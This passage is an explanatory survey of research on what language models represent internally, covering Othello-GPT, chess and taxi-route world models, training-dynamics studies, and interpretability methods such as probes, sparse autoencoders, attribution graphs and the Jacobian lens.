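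Andreas found similar patterns in work on real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable and could predict the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron high or low controlled the tone of the network's writing. In a later experiment on questions that people often get wrong online, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. So the model could answer more questions correctly than it usually did. Andreas stressed that such experiments show only limited aspects of belief and intention, not a general model of the human mind.

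On this account, persuasion is a normal part of writing, because people who communicate partly intend to make someone else act. A model that predicts what salesmen, prosecutors and charities write should learn something about how their aims shape their words. Text also contains replies, which the model can predict better if it learns which appeals tend to work, at least on people who write back. If the model represents a writer's aim in a form that affects its output, researchers might be able to find and change that representation, as they did with the tone of the reviews.

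### The model and its characters

The "simulators" account puts more weight on the difference between a model and the characters it produces. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model as a simulator "capable of role-playing an infinity of characters". The model is often compared to the laws of physics, which govern chess players and falling rocks alike but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a base model can continue a story as the swindler or as the widow he is courting. A lower loss should make its clever characters cleverer and its fools more convincingly foolish.

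Strategic behavior is harder to attribute to a language model because the same parameters can produce many characters. One character's honesty in a negotiation is weak evidence about how the next will behave. As *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* explains, a claim that a language model can do something means that someone has found an entity based on the model that can do it. An inventory of strategic abilities would therefore have to cover characters that nobody has yet prompted.

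Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so the word "simulator" can mislead by suggesting that the model only re-enacts what the writer did. A seller knows her own lowest price, while a model predicting her messages has to infer it from the way she writes. Shai and colleagues note that generating a process often takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting it. For example, Mess3 has only three hidden states, but an observer's beliefs about it can take infinitely many values. Training on prediction could therefore make a model better at reading people than anyone whose writing it was trained on. An agent could use that skill in a negotiation even if none of the model's characters normally shows it.

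Both accounts are about prediction, so they fit base models best. Post-training that rewards an agent for getting good deals might give it more stable aims than a character in a story has.

### The view that models only reproduce surface statistics

The deflationary view is that none of this hidden structure is necessary. Beckmann and Queloz, who argue against this view, describe it as the claim that a language model works like an enormous version of the old n-gram models, which counted how often one word followed a particular string of words. On this view, the model writes "dog" after "The best pet is a" because people usually do.

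A model could predict the next word by counting strings, but it could also do so by working out who is speaking. Another argument comes from "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, as if it had replaced many memorised cases with a rule. Experiments that alter a model's internals give stronger evidence. In a model trained on Amazon reviews, changing one neuron changed the tone of the reviews it wrote. Researchers have found related structure in models trained on board games and navigation.

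Still, the deflationary view is partly right about some models. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted twelve language models with long sequences from hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the researchers could also read the ideal observer's belief from the activations almost perfectly. But when the process required long memory, replacing the activations in the first few layers with those from another sequence did not shift the predictions as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, such replacements failed entirely, although the belief was easy to read there too. The best description of what drove Qwen's predictions was a rule that weighed only the last few symbols, much like the lazy predictor in the two-speaker example. These models were learning the processes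 from a prompt, whereas Shai and colleagues' models were trained on them, so both results can be right.

Another deflationary argument is about meaning. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages passing between two people on land. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus never learns what the messages mean, and that difficult enough questions would reveal this. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) replies that training text is more than bare form, because people who understood the language wrote it. It adds that most people use words like "bacteria" with only a vague idea of what they refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the statistical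 patterns in text can carry an implicit connection to the world.

An inventory does not require settling this dispute. If the octopus had learned which messages make people send money, that would belong in the inventory whether or not it knew what money was.

### What the argument leaves open

Even if a model has learned more than surface statistics, a low loss does not determine how it has organised what it learned. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the others were trained in the usual way, by gradually reducing the error. In the evolved network, separate neurons handled recognisable parts of the design. In the conventionally trained networks, several mechanisms did the same job, and changes to one part affected others.

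Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be similarly "fractured", for example with one mechanism for arithmetic in physics problems and another for arithmetic in calculus. A model might likewise use unrelated mechanisms to haggle over cars and rents, so understanding one would tell a researcher little about the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two networks can give the same output for every observed input and still respond differently when someone intervenes inside them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found neatly separate dimensions in their experiments, which is evidence against fracturing. But their models learned from artificial processes with clean parts, and Kumar and colleagues' networks each learned a single picture, so neither result establishes what happens in a large language model.

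The argument also does not guarantee that training will find a particular distinction. Suppose that telling bluffs from sincere offers lowered the loss by 0.3 bits on one token in every million. Over 17 trillion tokens, the total reduction would be about 5 million bits, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0000003 bits per token. A finite model might learn the distinction, use a shortcut that works for the obvious cases, or use its parameters for something more common.

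We also cannot tell from the argument where a representation will be or what form it will take. In the process with two random bits, the ideal observer's beliefs showed up only when all the model's layers were taken together, not in any single layer. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly, but linear regression cannot recover the beliefs from it. Shai and colleagues could find the triangle in their Mess3 model because they had calculated every belief in advance, which nobody can do for an agent haggling over a bicycle.

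## Experiments on models whose training data are fully known

Anyone can work out the true position in a board game from the list of moves. Researchers have therefore trained transformers only on game records or routes, then looked inside them for a representation of the board or map. Because the researchers know every training example, they can be sure that no model copied a diagram or rule book.

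### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares that do not appear in the record of that move.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games, which they generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model had 8 layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The training data contained no boards or rules, and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5.

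Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93% to 0.01%. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained model. Probes with a small hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained model, but such probes can do some of the calculation themselves.

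The researchers obtained stronger evidence by adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then letting the model finish its prediction. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no series of legal moves could produce the altered board, and the average was 0.06. The model could not have memorised what to play on those boards, because no game reaches them.

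The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same model represents each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or empty. A linear probe trained on those labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding one direction to the residual stream at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors per case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

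Li and colleagues knew the exact state of every board, but the labels they chose still kept them from finding the model's simple representation of it. The same could happen with an agent that haggles sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. If it represents "my limit" and "the other side's limit", a linear probe for "the buyer's limit" might fail.

### Othello as many local rules

A person would work out the board position by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, one per move, and Othello-GPT has 8. Researchers who examined the model's internals in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. For example, when a player has just taken A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same pattern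 elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such neurons with decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about the board. If a short chain of questions predicts when a neuron is active, the neuron probably follows a logical rule.

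Othello-GPT does not always need to work out the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right. This happened more often as the game went on, perhaps because a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to have more than one way to reach an answer. An inventory that listed only "the board" would be correct but would omit most of how Othello-GPT plays.

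### Chess and the skill of the players

Unlike the random Othello games, which contain no strategy, the training data in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) were 16 million games that people had played on the chess website Lichess. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict each game's written record one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not replaying old games.

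A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% on an untrained model. Karvonen also tested whether the model used this internal board. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction corresponding to that piece from the activations, without changing the record of the game. Judged against a board without that piece, 92% of the edited model's moves were legal, compared with about 41% of the unedited model's.

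The model also estimated how good the players were, although it was given only their moves. Lichess gives each player an Elo rating, a measure of skill based on results. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained model reached 69.3%, so training accounts for only part of the accuracy.

To find out whether this estimate affected play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". Subtracting the vector cut the larger model's win rate against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

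Karvonen argues that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model then predicts weak moves. The skill probe supports this, as it classed 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The vector seems to have brought out ability the model already had, much as the "Professor Smith" prompt did for factual questions. A test using only these scrambled positions would have underestimated the model's ability by more than half.

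This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn strategic information from transcripts alone. Nobody marked the moves as good or bad, and training did not reward the model for winning. But the skill vector represents only how well someone plays, not how the model finds good moves. Karvonen also cautions that chess has fixed rules and none of the ambiguity of natural language.

### Taxi routes and a tangled map

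In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) questioned whether legal moves and accurate probes are enough to show that a model has learned the right map. They trained transformers on routes through a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained a model with 89 million parameters on shortest routes (120 million tokens) and two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on shortest routes with varied street lengths (1.7 billion tokens) and the other on random walks (4.7 billion tokens).

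All three did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

However, a legal next move can be weak evidence that a model has learned a game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A model that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

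They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same directions should be possible from there. The researchers scored how well each model met this condition, where a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. They also drew a map from true routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of errors alone could not explain the distortions. To test detours, they replaced some of each model's choices with random legal turns. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's choices reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk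 model was much less affected, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its choices were replaced.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 tests, they changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, and never did so without the edit. For 89% of the streets they tested, they could also read from the activations which intersection came next.

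They concluded that the model has learned the map correctly but sometimes fails to track its position. Its representations of the intersections overlap in a small part of the residual stream. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at a different intersection. The rides that produced the tangled map often led to this situation. They began a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

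When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The second score is still well short of 1, so the correction solved only part of the problem.

Only the random-walk model has an accurate map. In the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could read fewer than a fifth of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to be right about models trained on efficient routes. A model can predict those routes without learning much about the streets they don't use.

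Their tests on Othello show the same pattern. Li and colleagues had trained one model on random games and another on championship games. The first did well, but the second did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. There were only about 140,000 championship games, however, so the cause could be the amount of data as well as its kind. Karvonen suspected the amount, and his chess model formed a clear representation of the board from 16 million human games.

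### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

A model may also have a good map for one task and fail to use it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the size of that force is

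$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

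In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had encoded positions. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. To an untrained model, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as any other pair. Even after training, the best linear readout of the coordinates from the token representations had an R² of only 0.86. This inaccuracy makes gravity hard to calculate, because the force depends on the distance between bodies.

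Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. A model that could use the previous 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. Linear probes recovered the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. In a model that could use only the last two positions, probes instead recovered the Newtonian force with an R² of about 0.999. The model with the longer history made better predictions, so the objective of predicting orbits did not favor Newton's description.

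This reply is limited because Liu and colleagues simplified the original task and relied on probes without intervening to check whether the models used what the probes found. They also did not repeat the earlier team's test of whether a model applies Newton's law when it learns a new task.

### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

The studies that found representations of boards and maps inside models tested whether the information was present and whether it affected the next move. Vafa and his colleagues tested whether a model behaved consistently over long or unusual sequences, and whether what it had learned carried over to new tasks. A model may do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

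Local rules are one possible reason. Together, they can produce the right board in nearly every ordinary game. But a rule about A4, B4 and C4 may not help with an unfamiliar position or a new question about the whole board.

Next-token training may also teach a model to group situations by what can happen next. Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether they applied the labels consistently. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same board the same label (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. In a related test, models often predicted a board that had some discs wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

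Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. They think this makes the model more reliable, because if it mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn will still be legal. A haggling agent might likewise represent two sellers in much the same way because both would reject the next offer, even though only one is bluffing. That could work until a later message depended on whether the seller was bluffing. The belief-state experiments showed that a model can keep information for later tokens, but the taxi model shows that it may not use that information reliably.

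### Watching features form in open language models

To study how representations develop in a model trained on ordinary text rather than on games or routes, researchers use open models whose developers have saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from different points in training. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, with the text in the same order for every model size. The OLMo models also come with saved checkpoints and published training data.

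Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features with crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and find features shared across several checkpoints. They found that most features began to form around a specific point in training, and that more complex patterns emerged later. They described an early stage of "statistical learning" followed by one of "feature learning", and connected changes in features to performance on tests.

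*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar progression in Pythia. Early features detected particular word pieces, such as the "-ists" in "elitists". Later ones covered broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, like "refusal" from "refuse". These changes continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a model's contents can still be changing when its test score is flat.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, examined 25 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters). Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99% were active by the end, at step 143,000. Physics and mathematics appeared earlier than history and biology. But the researchers identified the concepts using only the final checkpoint. If an earlier checkpoint represented physics in a different form, their method would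 have missed it, so the concepts may have appeared earlier than the figures suggest.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoided naming features. They measured how many directions the activations use. Their models included Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2, with 1 billion and 7 billion, over a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the activations at the last token. They then calculated the effective rank,

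$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activations' variance along direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If it all lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1.

The training loss fell steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. It dropped quickly while the developers were still raising the learning rate, then grew two- to threefold. In the second phase, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in the third phase, when the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. Scores on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose in the second and third phases.

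These measurements do not show that the concentration caused the better answers, because many other things change during training. Effective rank also does not measure what any direction represents, so two models could have the same rank and entirely different features. In post-training, training on examples and preferences increased the effective rank, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced it and made the outputs less varied.

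### From small models to trillions of tokens

The game experiments establish that training on prediction alone can produce representations of things the text never states, and that a model can use these representations. That conclusion does not depend on the models being small. It is harder to infer what a much larger model will represent and how reliably it will use those representations.

People usually write about purposeful behaviour. Real negotiations are more like championship games or efficient taxi routes than random walks, because few people make absurd offers just to see what happens. Models trained on such behaviour did worse in several of these experiments. Training on trillions of tokens may make up for this where examples are plentiful, as 16 million human games seem to have done in chess, but perhaps not for unusual kinds of bargaining.

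Vafa and colleagues found the same gap between performance and consistency in large language models. They gave models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

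Large models also have to fit far more into each parameter. The random-walk taxi model had about three training tokens per parameter, while the smaller Apertus model had about 2,000. Othello-GPT could use all 25 million of its parameters for one board, which left room for many separate rules. A language model with less room might learn more general methods, or it might let more features overlap and confuse them more often, as the taxi model confused intersections.

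Finally, researchers studying a large language model have no known list of features to look for, as they do with the 64 squares of an Othello board. Crosscoders can find candidate features without such a list, but researchers still have to work out what each feature means and whether the model uses it.

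## Methods for reading the inside of large models and what they have found

Researchers have no list of the features in a large language model, so they must either choose a property to search for or use a method that proposes candidates. The methods also differ in whether they show only that information is present or also that the model uses it.

### Probes and a map of the night sky

A probe starts from a question the researcher already has, such as whether a model keeps track of where cities are. The researcher runs the model on the names of many cities, records an activation $h_i$ for each one, and looks up the city's true coordinates $y_i$. Linear regression then finds the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

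$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (W h_i + b) \rVert^2$$

The test is whether the same $W$ and $b$ also give the right coordinates for cities left out of the fit. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from Meta's Llama 2 models. They used a flat map of the world, with latitude and longitude as its axes.

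Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulas and star clusters) into 25 unfinished sentences that did not mention coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". At each layer, they kept only the eight directions in which the activations varied most, fitted a probe to all the objects but one, and used it to predict the position of the omitted object on a sphere.

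At the best layers, the probes explained 65% to 85% of the variance in position in six of the seven models, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map is accurate enough to find the right part of the sky but not to point a telescope. The map was also round, since the distances between activations showed no trace of the seam a flat chart has where its left and right edges should join.

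These results show only that the map is present in the models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not alter it to test whether the models' answers would change, and their results give some reason to doubt that the models rely on it. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had only a weak map, yet when they asked it directly for coordinates, it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree. The other models can also recall coordinates much more precisely than their maps represent them. The map weakened when the prompts were about something else, such as a star's temperature. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) traces the map's spherical shape to the statistics of text organised by position in the sky, such as stargazing guides. A model might therefore arrange the stars this way because it helps to predict which names appear together, and use a different mechanism to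 recall exact coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a question in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of directions from a dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i$, which is never negative, is how strongly that entry is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

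The first term penalises differences between the original activation and the rewritten one. The second penalises every active entry, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. An entry therefore stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most entries are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each of the few active entries corresponds to a single concept, even where the model's neurons respond to several.

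For the 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features refers to the largest dictionary. But about 65% of the entries in that dictionary never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, so the number of working features was closer to 12 million.

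The algorithm does not name the entries, so a person or another model has to look at the passages that activate an entry most strongly and work out what they have in common. One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet was easy to name because it responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs.

An active entry shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic tested the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge by fixing it at ten times its highest normal value, after which Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the entry can affect what the model says, but a test at such an extreme value is weak evidence about how the model uses the entry in ordinary text.

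### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained a network of sparse features to reproduce what the model's MLP layers add to the residual stream. For each prompt, they added back whatever this substitute got wrong and held the model's attention patterns fixed. Under those conditions, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

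$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. If "Texas" has an activation of 5 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The researchers removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features until the graph was small enough to read.

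The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas had two routes. One went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the researchers confirmed it by replacing Texas with California. The other went straight from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had also memorised the link between the two cities.

More surprisingly, when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose a word several tokens ahead and wrote towards it, although training rewards a model for one token at a time. Asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

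To build an attribution graph, a researcher chooses a prompt and an output to explain, and the method finds the features that contribute to that output. The graph shows only how the substitute network uses these features, so Anthropic checked its main findings by changing features in the original model, as it did with the rhymes. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

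### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes a model to say them, immediately or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models.

The residual stream is easy to read at the last layer, because the model multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to give every token a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers, but often yields meaningless fragments because the activations there are not yet in the final layer's format. The J-lens first translates the activations into that format and then applies the table.

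To build the translation, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. Averaging over all the positions and passages gives one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{passage}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\, t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\, t}} \right]$$

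The averaging separates general tendencies from passing ones. Suppose a small push in some direction makes "spider" more likely in passages about webs, gardens and horror films, but makes "eight" more likely only in a passage about counting legs. After averaging, the direction counts mainly as a "spider" direction. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the strength in these Jacobians comes from effects on the nearest tokens and from a few positions, and proposes discarding the rest as noise.

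To read an activation, the researchers apply the matrix, rescale the result as the model would, and convert it to scores over the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successively higher layers. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from its earlier layers. It gave "red" from early on, so it did not show the intermediate step.

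Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculate

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ measures how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and nothing else in it changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appears in the readings from its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model answers 6.

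Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for with the J-lens, because it scores the whole vocabulary, but they do have to choose which words to swap. The J-lens comes closer than a probe to showing that the model uses a concept, because its calculation starts from effects on the output. However, those effects are averaged over other texts, so a reading shows what the activation would tend to make the model produce. Researchers need a swap or a deletion to show that the model used the concept in a particular case.

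### Evidence for a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-lens identifies a workspace, a small set of representations that a model can report, maintain and apply to many tasks. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised processes in the brain can share it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

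The method looks for directions that make the model say things, so some link with reporting is partly a result of the method itself. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby", as expected. They therefore also tested whether other directions carrying the same concept would work as well. Without using the J-lens, they derived a vector for each concept from the model's activations when someone asked about it, then split the vector in two. The J-space component was the closest match that a combination of 16 J-lens vectors could provide, and the other part was the remainder.

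The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The researchers had scaled both parts to the same size, which magnified the J-space component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so the test compares the directions of the two parts, not their usual strengths.

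Reasoning is a better test of the workspace idea, because the method does not look for it directly. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, replacing the J-lens vector for that step with another produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the intermediate step (such as "France") first and then the answer ("Paris"). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so that swapping the country also swaps the capital.

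Many tasks can use the same vector. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept had barely appeared in the J-lens readings, as with numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

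Other tasks bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, a swap changed the model's answer about how many characters were in a line, but not where it broke the line when writing. In both cases the model had the information in at least two forms and used only one of them to answer questions.

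The researchers then deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification was nearly unchanged. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. A haggling agent's well-practised tactic might therefore barely show in the J-lens readings, while a plan it worked out for a particular seller might appear clearly.

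### The size and place of the workspace

About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, judged against random directions. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the random directions explained. These shares depend on how many vectors the researchers allow in the combination, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. With 25 vectors instead of 16, the J-space component of a typical intermediate concept rose to 10–15%.

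A direction that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that variance measures how much activity lies along a direction, while a behavioural test measures what happens when someone changes that activity. The rest of the activation is also necessary for writing grammatical Spanish and breaking lines in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with sparse autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction of the features aligned with the J-space. The others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. A complete account of the workspace would therefore leave out most of the features a sparse autoencoder finds.

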